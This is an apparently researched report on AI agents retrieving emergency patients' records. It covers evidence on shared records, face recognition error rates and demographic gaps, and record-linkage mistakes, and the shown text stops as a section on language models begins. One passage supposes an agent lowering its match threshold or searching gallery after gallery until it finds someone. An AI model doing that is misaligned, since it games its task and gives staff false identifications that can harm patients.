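Faster access to records seems to shorten emergency visits. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on Quality of Care*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Everson and colleagues of 2,163 patients at an academic hospital whose doctors had used outside records. Each hour saved in getting the record was associated with a stay about 53 minutes shorter and slightly fewer scans and admissions. Getting the record through a health information exchange saved almost an hour on average. In Taiwan, doctors used a national record system more between 2013 and 2019.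 *Improvement the Healthcare Quality of Emergency Department after the Cloud-Based System* links this increase to fewer patients spending over 48 hours in the emergency departments of major hospitals, though much else could have changed in those six years.

Savings are harder to establish. Two studies in the 2015 review found lower emergency costs per patient when an exchange was available, but neither compared the savings with the department's total spending.

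Much of the evidence on medication errors is clinicians' opinion. In a survey of clinicians using Scotland's Emergency Care Summary, a shared record drawn from family doctors' files, 34% said that it had changed a clinical decision. Users also credited the summary with reducing drug interactions and adverse reactions. The survey appears in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review of 22 studies, none of them a prospective controlled trial. A changed decision isn't always a better one, and the change may be minor. In El Paso, both doctors agreed in 69% of cases that the earlier record would change their approach, but in only 9% that it was worth "a great deal".

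None of the 34 studies in the 2015 review measured deaths, and none was designed to look for harms. *The Impact of Health Information Exchange on In-Hospital and Postdischarge Mortality* measured deaths among older Americans with Alzheimer's disease who were readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Patients readmitted to a different hospital that shared an exchange with the first had 39% lower mortality during their stay than patients who returned to the same hospital. Mortality after discharge did not differ between the two groups.

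It is hard to credit this apparently large benefit to the records, because a hospital that readmits its own patient already has the file. Shared records might help a second hospital match the first, but they don't explain why it would do much better. The patients who went to a different hospital may have differed in some way that the analysis missed.

*The impact of electronic health records on care of heart failure patients* compared 5,166 adults at three emergency departments by whether the department already had their records. At two of the departments, doctors ordered fewer drugs for patients with records, and those patients were less likely to die if they were admitted to a hospital ward. At the third, the only difference was that patients with records spent about a third longer in the emergency department. The researchers considered the cause undetermined. A lookup can reasonably be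 expected to shorten visits and perhaps reduce repeated tests, but the number of lives it would save is unknown.

### How often staff look and what they find

By 2021, 62% of American hospitals could send, receive, find and integrate outside records, according to *Patterns and predictors of clinician use of interoperability tools*. But staff don't always use the technology they have. In one example from *Post-Ischemic Stroke Cardiovascular Risk Prevention and Management*, an exchange played a part in the care of only 2.3% of 271,305 emergency patients. Scotland's summary was used much more heavily. It was accessed about 230,000 times a month in a country of just over five million people.

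England introduced a similar Summary Care Record, which lists a patient's medicines, allergies and past bad reactions to drugs. Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues studied its first year at four sites in *Introduction of shared electronic records* (2008), using 250 staff interviews and 1,500 hours of observation, and reported mixed results. The team's later evaluation found that by early 2010, staff at participating out-of-hours clinics and walk-in centres opened a summary in about 4% of encounters, and in about 21% of those where the patient had one. Some summaries were incomplete or wrong, and clinicians checked them against other sources. The evaluation found no direct proof that the record made care safer, but its findings were consistent with the record preventing medication errors on rare but important occasions.

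Large exchanges also have gaps. American emergency clinicians interviewed for *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange* said their exchange usually had what they needed, but records from psychiatric facilities and small independent practices were often missing. One doctor said most patients saw the same outside heart specialists, yet heart tracings from those specialists almost never appeared. Clinicians expected to phone and wait for a fax to get records from veterans' hospitals. An agent would run into the same gaps, without a clinician's local knowledge of where they are.

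### Why opened records can look harmful or helpful

Doctors open a patient's records when the patient is very ill, when the symptoms are puzzling, or when they suspect that another hospital has useful information. Comparing these patients with everyone else can therefore give a misleading estimate of how much the records help, a problem known as selection bias.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an emergency department sees 800 patients with simple problems, of whom 1% would die, and 200 with complex problems, of whom 10% would die. Doctors open outside records for 40 of the simple cases and 100 of the complex ones, which prevents a fifth of the deaths among those patients. The death rate is then 5.9% among patients with an opened record and 2.0% among the rest. The lookups saved lives, but someone who compared only these two rates would conclude that they nearly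 tripled the risk of death.

Bias can also work in the other direction, making record checks look more helpful than they are. When a patient dies ten minutes after arriving, nobody has time to open a record, so the death is counted among patients whose records were not checked. Doctors may also be more willing to check records when a patient is stable.

The studies of Alzheimer's disease and heart failure avoided this problem by comparing patients whose records were available, whether or not anyone opened them, with patients whose records were not. But patients whose records a hospital already holds have usually been there before, and they may differ from newcomers in their health, their insurance or how early they seek help. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. Random assignment, as in the trial by Overhage and colleagues, deals with both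 kinds of bias.

Selection also affects what clinicians say about usefulness. In *Impact of Health Information Exchange on Emergency Medicine Clinical Decision Making*, Gordon, Bernard and colleagues (2015) interviewed emergency staff within two hours after they requested outside information. The interviews recorded the reasons for each request while memories were fresh, but covered only patients for whom someone had already thought a request worthwhile.

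If an agent searched for every patient's record, the average benefit per patient would probably be smaller than in the cases doctors choose, because many patients have only sprained ankles or minor cuts. But the agent would also sometimes find an important fact that no doctor had reason to suspect. A hospital could measure the overall effect by letting an agent search for a random half of its patients and comparing outcomes for everyone in both halves, including those for whom it found nothing.

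### Which facts are worth finding

The Miami paramedics ranked eight kinds of information by importance. They put the patient's identity first, followed by earlier medical conditions, allergies, medicines and emergency contacts. They placed the preferred hospital second to last, although the choice of hospital was the only decision the app clearly changed. Their ranking reflects what they expected to need across many emergencies. The table instead lists four facts according to the early decisions they can change.

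| Fact | What it can change early on | How an entry can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | Choice of hospital, head scan, drugs to reverse the effect | The patient has stopped the drug or never took it |
| Drug allergy | Choice of antibiotic or painkiller | The reaction was mild, was a side effect, or happened decades ago |
| Implanted device | Whether an MRI scan is safe, where to place defibrillator pads | A surgeon has since replaced or removed the device |
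| Refusal of treatment | Whether to start or continue resuscitation | The patient has changed their mind, or the refusal covers other circumstances |

For an injured patient, the most useful entry in a medical record may be a prescription for blood thinners. An elderly person who seems well after a fall may be bleeding inside the skull, and these drugs make that more dangerous. Misra and colleagues point out that a crew that knows about them can drive straight to a trauma centre, which avoids a second transfer. But a prescription doesn't prove that the patient is taking the drug, and medicine lists can go out of date within days, so a pharmacy's record of a recent collection is better evidence than an old hospital letter. Blood tests can detect some of these drugs, but usually only after the crew has chosen a hospital.

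An allergy entry can stay in a patient's file for life, even if it was never right. About one American patient in ten has a recorded penicillin allergy, but when specialists test such patients, roughly nine in ten can tolerate the drug. The earlier invented example assumed that the patient's own record was accurate. If only one label in ten is right, a patient whose file lists the allergy has just a 10% chance of having it, even when the agent has found the right file. That is barely above the example's threshold of about 9% for withholding the antibiotic. An agent should therefore fetch the description and date of the reaction as well as the drug's name, because "Throat swelled, needed adrenaline, 2024" is much stronger evidence than "rash in childhood".

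Entries about implanted devices go out of date slowly, because replacing a pacemaker takes an operation. But staff can often find a pacemaker without the record, by feeling it under the skin or seeing it on an X-ray. The record is most useful for identifying the exact model, which determines whether an MRI scan is safe, and that question seldom arises in the first few minutes.

The age of a record matters most for a refusal of resuscitation, because a patient can withdraw it at any time and may tell only a relative or another hospital. In the earlier example, a team had to be about 98% sure of a refusal before obeying it. If an agent is 99% sure that it has found the right person's record, and 98% of recorded refusals still stand, the chance that this patient still refuses is about 97%. That is below the 98% needed, so the team should start resuscitation while someone checks.

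## How accurate face recognition is in tests

An agent trying to identify a patient who has no documents and can't speak may start with a face search. It can be 99% sure of having the right record only if that search and the steps after it almost never fail. The best software now makes very few errors with clear, front-facing photographs, even in a gallery of 12 million people, but far more with small or blurred images. Even accurate software can return mostly wrong matches when few of the people it searches for are in the gallery.

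### How a one-to-many search works

The software finds the face in the image, aligns it, and runs it through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called a template. A well-trained network produces similar templates for two photographs of the same person, so the software scores the similarity of two faces by comparing their templates. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) explain in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that the template mixes everything visible in a face, including scars, expression and age, so it is hard to tell which features produced a match.

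The results of a search depend on how the operator has set it up. An investigative search returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight highest scorers, for a person to examine. An identification search returns only candidates who score above a threshold, so it can return nobody. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an investigative search always returns somebody, so every search for a person outside the gallery produces a false alarm. An agent that acts without human review therefore needs a threshold.

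The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return that person. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines both rates for a particular gallery size and threshold, and either rate is hard to interpret without those two values.

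*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between false matches and misses in very low-resolution photographs. One threshold accepted 63% of the people who were in the gallery, but also 38% of those who were not. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 48% and 17%.

### How gallery size affects false matches

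Let f be the false match rate, the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. The chance that one such comparison correctly produces no match is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N comparisons in a gallery of N people produce no match is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

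If a search compares a face with N people on a list, and each comparison has a chance f of a false match, the chance that the search produces a false match is about N × f, as long as that chance is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with a list of 500 known cheats. If f is one in a million, about one search in 2,000 produces a false match, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would wrongly flag about five of them.

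National databases are much larger. If f is one in 100 million, the chance of a false match is about 10% with 10 million people in the gallery and 92% with 250 million.

Operators usually respond by raising the threshold. To bring the rate for 250 million people back to 10%, f would have to fall to about one in 2.5 billion. The software would then miss more people whose correct match scores low because the stored photograph is old or the new one is blurred. Grother adds that some algorithms don't follow the formula and keep their false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows.

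### How often a match is right

The chance that a match is wrong depends partly on how many of the people searched for are in the gallery, so the false positive rate alone doesn't determine it. Suppose an agent searches for 1,000 people in the gallery of 10 million, and finds 90% of those who are in it. If 500 are in it, the agent gets 450 correct matches and about 48 false ones, so a match is right about 90% of the time. With the same software and threshold, if only 50 are in it, the agent gets 45 correct matches and about 90 false ones, so a match is right only a third of the time.

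| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match for someone not in it | Matches that are right if half are in it | Matches that are right if 5% are in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 90% | 33% |
| 250 million | 92% | 50% | 5% |

A face search that is right a third of the time could still help in the earlier allergy example, which needed only a 4% chance that the record belonged to the patient. Using the same search to find a refusal of resuscitation would be dangerous, because that decision needed a chance of about 98%.

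The Birmingham audit suggests that few unidentified patients may be in a hospital's own gallery. If 10% of them are in a gallery of 500,000, and f is again one in 100 million, about 95% of matches will be right. If the gallery holds 10 million people and still includes 10% of the patients, only about half of matches will be right.

A larger gallery should contain more of the people an agent meets, which partly offsets the problem. If a database covered 95% of a country's adults, few searches would be for anyone outside it. But the table assumes that the software never confuses people who are in the gallery. That becomes less realistic as the gallery grows, because a lookalike's photograph is more likely to score higher than the person's own.

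### NIST's results with clear photographs

NIST runs the main public tests of face recognition. It keeps its test photographs secret, so developers can't tune their software to them. According to NIST's programme page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated), testing is ongoing and a developer can submit new software every four months.

In June 2026, Grother said that a face search will succeed every time if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the gallery contains a photograph of the person that isn't too old, and the new image is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. Grother lists twins and covered faces among the exceptions.

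As a demonstration, Grother added a personal portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched it with other photographs using ten algorithms. The portrait ranked first, with a high score, even when the search photo was a full side view or showed the head tilted by 55 degrees. A few other photos produced weak matches or none. The results show that the best software can match faces in poses far from passport style, though one person's photographs can't establish an error rate.

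The published error rates are very low. In the test with 12 million mugshots (police booking photographs), the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, a trade report from April 2025. The best result in February 2023 was 0.12%, based on a figure in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it now ranked first in the mugshot searches and that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

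These rates depend on where NIST sets the threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of the 2023 tests, describes a threshold that limited false positives to 0.3% of searches. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reports that in 2024 NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people in the gallery, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 5% of the people an agent searched for were in the gallery, about 98% of its matches would be right at those rates. That only just reaches the level needed for obeying a refusal of resuscitation, and it doesn't include errors in finding the right record.

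NIST's 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, covered software submitted in late 2018 and included side views, webcam pictures and uncontrolled photographs as well as mugshots. Although results were good on average, similarity scores could not separate true matches from false ones in at least 5% of images, so a person had to review them. The report attributed the remaining errors largely to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. Seven years later, Grother still lists all three among the main causes of error, along with searches for children.

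Ageing reduces accuracy most for people whose stored photograph dates from their early teens. In one of NIST's tests, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million people. When the new photograph was taken ten years after the stored one, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who were young teenagers in the stored photograph. It was most accurate for people who were between 30 and 60 in their stored photograph. A patient in their twenties whose only stored photograph came from school would therefore be harder to find than a middle-aged patient with an equally old photograph.

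Even a perfect photograph of an identical twin may match both twins. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, according to Grother. Twins also share a date of birth and often a surname, so the details staff normally use to catch a mistake may match as well.

### Blurred and low-resolution images

In an experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, face recognition software was nearly perfect with clear photographs but failed badly with poor ones. The researchers used police photographs of 12,926 Black men and searched for 2,123 of them in galleries of various sizes, the largest containing all the men. They left some of the search photographs clear and blurred others or reduced them to 18 or 14 pixels across. At 14 pixels, the eyes were only about five pixels apart.

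They compared three rules for deciding whether a man was in the gallery. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of enrolled men the rule wrongly treated as absent, and the second is the share of absent men it wrongly accepted.

| Decision rule | Clear photograph | Face 18 pixels wide | Face 14 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set for clear photographs | 0.2–1.1% / 0.1–0.3% | 56–77% / 0% | 98–99% / 0% |
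| The ideal threshold for each condition | 0.1–0.4% / 0.1–0.5% | 6–13% / 7–14% | 28–37% / 28–38% |
| Accept only if ten versions of the software agree | 0–0.1% / 6–8% | 9–22% / 3–4% | 54–72% / 2–3% |

With a threshold that worked well for clear photographs, face recognition software found almost nobody in the worst ones. The ideal threshold gave better results, but no operator could use it in practice, because setting it requires knowing the right answers in advance. Even with that threshold, when the software correctly determined that a man in a 14-pixel image was in the gallery, it identified him correctly only 66% to 84% of the time.

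The third rule uses ten separately trained versions of one program and accepts a match only if all ten rank the same person first. In the worst images, it found fewer than half of the enrolled men, but when it accepted a match for an enrolled man, the match was right at least 97% of the time. If 10% of the people an agent searches for are in a gallery of 12,500, about two thirds of the unanimous rule's matches on 14-pixel faces would be right, compared with about one in eight from the ideal threshold. The unanimous rule suits an agent when finding the wrong patient is worse than finding nobody.

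Gallery size mattered much less than image quality in this experiment. With 14-pixel faces, increasing the gallery from 2,500 to 12,500 men reduced the share correctly accepted at the ideal threshold from 72% to 64%. But NIST's galleries are about a thousand times larger, and Pangelinan and colleagues leave open whether image quality would still matter more at that scale. They also degraded good photographs in only one way at a time, whereas a real image may be dark, blurred and taken from the side all at once.

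Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested more kinds of damage, using computer-generated faces. They changed the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head position or resolution of images, then searched for matches in a gallery of 167 faces. Half of the images had no match in the gallery. Blur and low resolution caused the most misses. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. False positives were most common when the image was close to its original quality.

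Both experiments suggest that a bad image usually leads to no match, which would be safer for a patient than a false match. But an agent can't rely on this. Grother shows that some software gives high scores to tiny images of different people, and that turning the head can increase false matches as well as misses. Cuellar and colleagues found a low false positive rate, but a gallery of 167 faces offers few chances for a false match, so their result is weak evidence of how often false matches would occur in a national database.

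### Differences between groups

False matches are much more common for some groups than for others. NIST reported in 2019 that most algorithms had higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the very young and the old. Grother gives figures for a 2023 algorithm that compares two photographs at a time. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

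The differences also appear in one-to-many searches. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to produce false matches in about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women. In an example Grother highlights, the same threshold produced false matches in one in 16 searches for East Asian women.

Accuracy also depends on who is in the gallery, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and similar origin. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group, one in 10 million within the larger, and zero between them. A thousand searches per group for people who aren't in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger.

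This similarity makes errors harder to notice. If an agent retrieves the wrong record for an elderly Nigerian woman, the record will probably belong to another elderly woman of similar origin. A nurse who checks only age and sex would not notice the mistake.

Misses vary between groups as well. Cuellar and colleagues found that the software missed Asian and Black women more often than others, and that the gap widened as image quality fell. Black women also had some of the highest false positive rates, but that gap narrowed in worse images. An operator could raise the threshold to protect the group with the most false matches, but this would cause more misses in every group. A better algorithm may avoid those extra misses, since Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces.

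### How well people check a match

People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, so a doctor or nurse asked to confirm a match may not catch an error. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments with professional examiners. In one, examiners compared a photograph with the eight most similar passport pictures that older software had found among more than a million, and they picked the right person about 70% of the time. In another, better software made the examiners' task harder because the wrong candidates on its lists were closer lookalikes. Longer lists also led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices.

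Argueta and colleagues then tested what happens when a search puts a lookalike in front of a witness, as has happened before several wrongful arrests. Each of 104 students learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men, took a short break, and then viewed a lineup of six photographs one at a time. The lineup included either the man or, in his place, the lookalike that the software ranked highest in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

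| Lineup | Said the man was absent | Chose the lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike from 500 images | 59% | 8% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 56% | 9% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 38% | 20% |

The man was absent from all three of these lineups, so the correct answer was to reject them. Students rejected the lineup much less often when the lookalike came from the largest gallery. In most of the other wrong answers, students picked one of the five remaining photographs. When the man was present, just over half of the students picked him. Students who chose someone from the largest-gallery lineup were more confident than those who chose someone from the 5,000-image lineup, but not significantly more confident than those who chose someone from the 500-image lineup.

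The results don't transfer directly to a hospital. The students relied on memory, whereas a nurse can look at the patient and the stored photograph together. But even the largest gallery was tiny compared with a national database, and a search of millions of people could produce closer lookalikes. The study also used only eight target faces, and the researchers replaced two of the six from the first phase before testing the largest gallery.

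Many students relied on hairstyle and sometimes rejected real photographs of the man because his hair was different. Hospital staff could make the same mistake with a patient whose head they have shaved or bandaged. According to Grother, software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. People may do better than software with someone they know well, with twins, or when a small mark can rule out a match. A friend of the patient would therefore be a better check than a second doctor, and staff can also look for a scar or an old fracture that the record mentions.

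### An injured, moving or partly covered face

An agent in an emergency will often have a worse image than the ones in NIST's main tests. Swelling changes the shape of the face, blood hides the skin, and an oxygen mask covers the nose and mouth. An unconscious patient's eyes are usually closed, which Grother says can make recognition less reliable. Grother also names injury as a remaining cause of error, but gives no miss rate for it. The 0.07% error rate for mugshots therefore can't be applied to patients with facial injuries. A hospital would have to test the software on its own patients, including some whose photographs are not in the gallery.

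Resolution should be a smaller problem in the emergency department, because a nurse can hold a camera close to the patient's face. Video also lets the agent choose the sharpest frame, which helps with movement but not with swelling or a mask. Staff can capture more of the face by taking a photograph before fitting the mask, but they should not delay oxygen to do so.

The agent must also not keep searching until it gets a match. Grother describes a search that returns nobody at one threshold and two leads when the operator lowers it. An agent told to identify a patient might also lower the threshold, or try one gallery after another. If each search had a 1% chance of a false match, ten independent searches would have almost a 10% chance of at least one. The agent should therefore fix the threshold and the number of searches in advance, and report "no match" if those searches find nobody.

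Distance seriously limits face recognition from the car. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view captures about 96 pixels per metre at 10 metres. Human eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so only six pixels would separate a pedestrian's eyes, about the same as in the 18-pixel images of Pangelinan and colleagues. In those images, face recognition at the threshold set for clear photographs missed 56% to 77% of the men in the gallery. At 20 metres, three pixels would separate the eyes, fewer than in the worst images they tested. A camera with a higher resolution or a narrower view would do better, but the pedestrian would still have to face it.

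### How long a search takes

ROC, an American vendor, says its software can search 12 million records in 1.45 seconds. That is fast enough for a hospital, where finding and reading the patient's medical record would take much longer. If search time grows in proportion to the number of records, the same system would need about 0.06 seconds for 500,000 people and 30 seconds for 250 million. An operator could shorten the longer search by dividing it among more computers.

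In the earlier collision example, a 1.45-second search would finish half a second after the impact. A smaller gallery or faster hardware could shorten the search, but the car would still need time for the other steps.

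## How often people are linked to the wrong record

An agent with a patient's correct name still has to find the right file and estimate how likely that file is to be the patient's.

### How linkage software weighs evidence

Much linkage software still uses a method that Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, published in 1969 in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. The method compares two records field by field and gives each field two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is below 100% because people move house, change their names and make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

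Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u. Disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally well below one, and a blank field leaves them unchanged. Agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one because fewer people share it. The Canadian researcher Howard Newcombe gave rare values extra weight in 1959, according to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*.

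Software links two records if their combined ratio is above an upper threshold and keeps them apart if it is below a lower one. A person checks the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on false links and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for a person to check.

Their proof doesn't depend on how likely a match was before the comparison, because it limits the two kinds of error separately. But a doctor with one file open needs to know how likely it is to be the patient's. Bayes' theorem gives those odds by multiplying the ratios by the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before anyone has compared any fields.

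### A search among a million people

Suppose a file contains one record for each of a million people, including the patient. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is the patient's are 1 to 999,999. A bystander gives the patient's name, a nurse can see the patient's sex, and the agent finds a record that matches both. Suppose also that one person in 1,000 has the surname and one in 200 has the first name.

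| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Chance that the record is the patient's so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 0.1% |
| First name | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 15% |
| Sex | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 25% |
| Age band, judged by eye | 90% | 13% | 6.9 | 70% |
| Exact date of birth, replacing the age band | 96% | 0.004% | 24,000 | Over 99.9% |

When a record agrees on the first three fields, the odds that it is the patient's are 950 × 180 × 1.98 ÷ 999,999, or about 0.34 to 1. That is a probability of 25% (0.34 ÷ 1.34). A simple count gives the same answer. On average, 2.5 strangers' records in the file agree on all three fields, and the patient's own record agrees about 85% of the time, so about a quarter of the records that agree (0.85 out of 3.35) are the right ones.

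A 25% chance that the record is the right one is more than enough for the earlier allergy example, but only the exact date of birth gives the roughly 98% needed to follow a refusal of resuscitation. The rarity of the surname matters almost as much. Name and sex alone would give a 97% chance if one person in 100,000 had the surname, but only 3% if one in 100 did.

The example also assumes that the patient has a record in the file. If only one patient in ten does, as in the Birmingham audit, the prior odds are ten times lower. Name and sex then give a 3% chance that the match is correct, and the age band raises it to 19%. The exact date of birth still gives about 99.9%.

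A record can belong to the wrong person even when it is the only one an agent finds that matches the patient's name and sex. Such a match is right about 69% of the time if the patient is certainly in the file. If only one patient in ten is in the file, it is right about 4% of the time, because the record is much more likely to belong to a stranger.

### Why the calculation is too optimistic

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent, meaning that a chance match on one doesn't make a chance match on another more likely. First name and sex are not independent. Almost everyone called Maria is female, so once the first name matches, a match on sex adds hardly any evidence. Leaving sex out of the calculation lowers the 25% in the example to 15%.

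Some first names are also more common with certain surnames, because families from the same background tend to choose from the same names. If one person in 200 has the first name overall, but one in 40 among people with this surname, the ratio for the first name is 36 instead of 180. With both corrections, a match on name and sex has a 3% chance of being the right record instead of 25%, and adding the age band raises that to 19% instead of 70%. With the exact date of birth, the chance of a wrong record is still low, but it is about ten times higher than in the simple calculation, at one in 820 instead of one in 8,100.

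Errors in different identifiers can also have the same cause. If a patient is carrying a friend's driving licence, the name, sex and date of birth on it may all match the friend's file.

Fellegi and Sunter warned that the ratios cannot be interpreted as probabilities when fields are not independent. They still expected linkage to work well if the records contained enough identifying information, since the right record would usually score highest. That ranking helps a statistician merge two files, but an agent deciding whether to obey a patient's refusal of resuscitation needs the probability itself. The agent would therefore have to check its estimates against cases where the correct match is known.

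### Errors in hospital records

*Matching identifiers in electronic health records* (2013) found that between 16% and 41% of records at several healthcare organisations had the same first and last name as another record, depending on the organisation. When the date of birth also had to match, the range fell to between 0.2% and 15%. Some of these matching records belong to different people, and others belong to one person who was registered twice.

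The best-known figures come from the public hospital system of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) reports that the system had 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia, and that 231 of them shared a date of birth with at least one other. The article describes some as probable duplicates, but coincidence could account for all 231. If 2,488 different women had birth dates spread evenly over 25,000 days, about 236 would share a date with another woman.

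For a patient called Maria Garcia, a record with the right name and date of birth would be hers only about 90% of the time. Harris Health's *Verifying Patient Identification* tells staff to ask every patient for their name and date of birth, and to use further identifiers when two patients share both. An unconscious patient can't answer, so an agent would have to find another identifying detail, such as an address or a scar.

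*Overlaid medical records more dangerous than duplicates*, an article for hospital registration staff, cites research on a database of more than 85 million people. The combination of first name, last name and date of birth was unique for 98.81% of them. The other 1.19%, about a million people, shared all three with someone else.

Duplicate records can cause a failure even when an agent links the patient to a file that is theirs. Duplicates make up about 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (2026), and mistakes at registration cause most of them. The agent may open one file while the patient's allergy is recorded in the other, so the doctor sees an empty allergy field.

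*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (2015) used records from children's intensive care to test the method that links England's national hospital records. The researchers could measure both false and missed links because they had an independent set of patient identities. The method had a false link rate of 0.2% and a missed link rate of 4.1%. The missed links made the readmission rate look 3.8% lower than it was, because a returning child could appear to be a new patient. The researchers expected more errors in the national data, which are less complete.

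The English method relies heavily on the NHS number, which is unique to each patient (*Data Resource Profile*, 2017). An agent may not have such a number to search with, because the United States has no equivalent and an unidentified patient anywhere is unlikely to be carrying one.

Linking records between hospitals is harder still. Three American specialists wrote that it can fail up to half the time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *With a Hopeful Eye on Washington, Providers Continue Work on Patient-Matching Solutions*. Their figure comes from an opinion piece and describes the worst cases, so it is much weaker evidence than the English measurement.

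The most dangerous error may be an overlay, in which one person's information is entered in another person's record. No linkage method can detect it. For example, a clerk might open the wrong Maria Garcia's file and add the current patient's allergies. The name and date of birth would still match the file's owner exactly, so an agent looking her up would calculate a high probability that the file is hers and then read her an allergy list that is partly someone else's.

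### Who is missed most often

Missed links affect some groups more than others. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (2017) summarises systematic reviews that found the risk varied with gender, age, ethnicity, deprivation and health. The people missed were often vulnerable. The English intensive care study likewise found more linkage errors among Black, Asian and other minority ethnic patients, and among patients with missing data.

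This can happen under the 1969 method even without any field for ethnicity or income. If the patient in the earlier example with the exact date of birth has married and her file still has her old surname, the surname mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.05 instead of 950. The chance that the file is hers then falls from over 99.9% to about 30%, even though her first name, sex and date of birth all agree, so an agent with a strict threshold would reject it.

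People who move frequently also may not have a matching address to help identify them. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* (2018) lists changes of address, missing fields and recording mistakes as causes of error. The records of someone who sleeps in hostels or has recently immigrated are more likely to have all three.

A shortcut called blocking can cause more linkage errors. Two files of 100,000 records each form ten billion possible pairs, so software usually compares only records that already share something, such as a similar-sounding surname. If a clerk has entered a patient's first name as the surname, the software may never compare the right record. An agent looking for one patient needs far fewer comparisons and can often search the whole file.

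Lowering the threshold would find more of these patients, but it would also increase false links for everyone. An agent could instead use a lower threshold for allergies than for refusals of resuscitation.

### Matching by name alone: TransUnion v. Ramirez

The credit agency TransUnion was sued in the United States over a check that skipped most of this evidence. It sold lenders the check as an extra, to screen consumers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If a consumer's first and last names matched a name on the list, TransUnion marked the credit report as a "potential match". According to the law firm Severson & Werson, it compared nothing else at the time, although credit files normally contain dates of birth.

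In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw an alert in his file and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The company had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses.

In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, according to its opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) and SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to others could sue over the alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen theirs.

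Justice Clarence Thomas and the Court's three liberal justices dissented. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, Thomas argued that even the people whose reports stayed inside the company were harmed. The dispute was about who may sue, so the ruling did not approve matching by name alone.

Such alerts are so unreliable because a true match is unlikely to begin with. Hundreds of Americans may share a listed person's name, but at most one of them can be that person, and usually none is, because most people on the list live abroad. The alert was accurately labeled "potential", but the dealer treated it as a fact. A doctor in a hurry could do the same with an agent's "possible match".

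The ruling also means that, under American federal law, a person may have no claim for damages over a false link that sits unread in a database. The harm becomes much easier to prove once an agent fetches the record and passes it to someone who acts on it.

### Language models as record linkers

Banks have to compare their customers with sanctions lists, and researchers have used the same task to test language models. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released more than 750,000 pairs of records about people, companies and other entities. For most pairs, trained analysts had decided whether both records described the same entity. Smith and colleagues measured precision, the share of claimed links that are right, and recall, the share of true links found.

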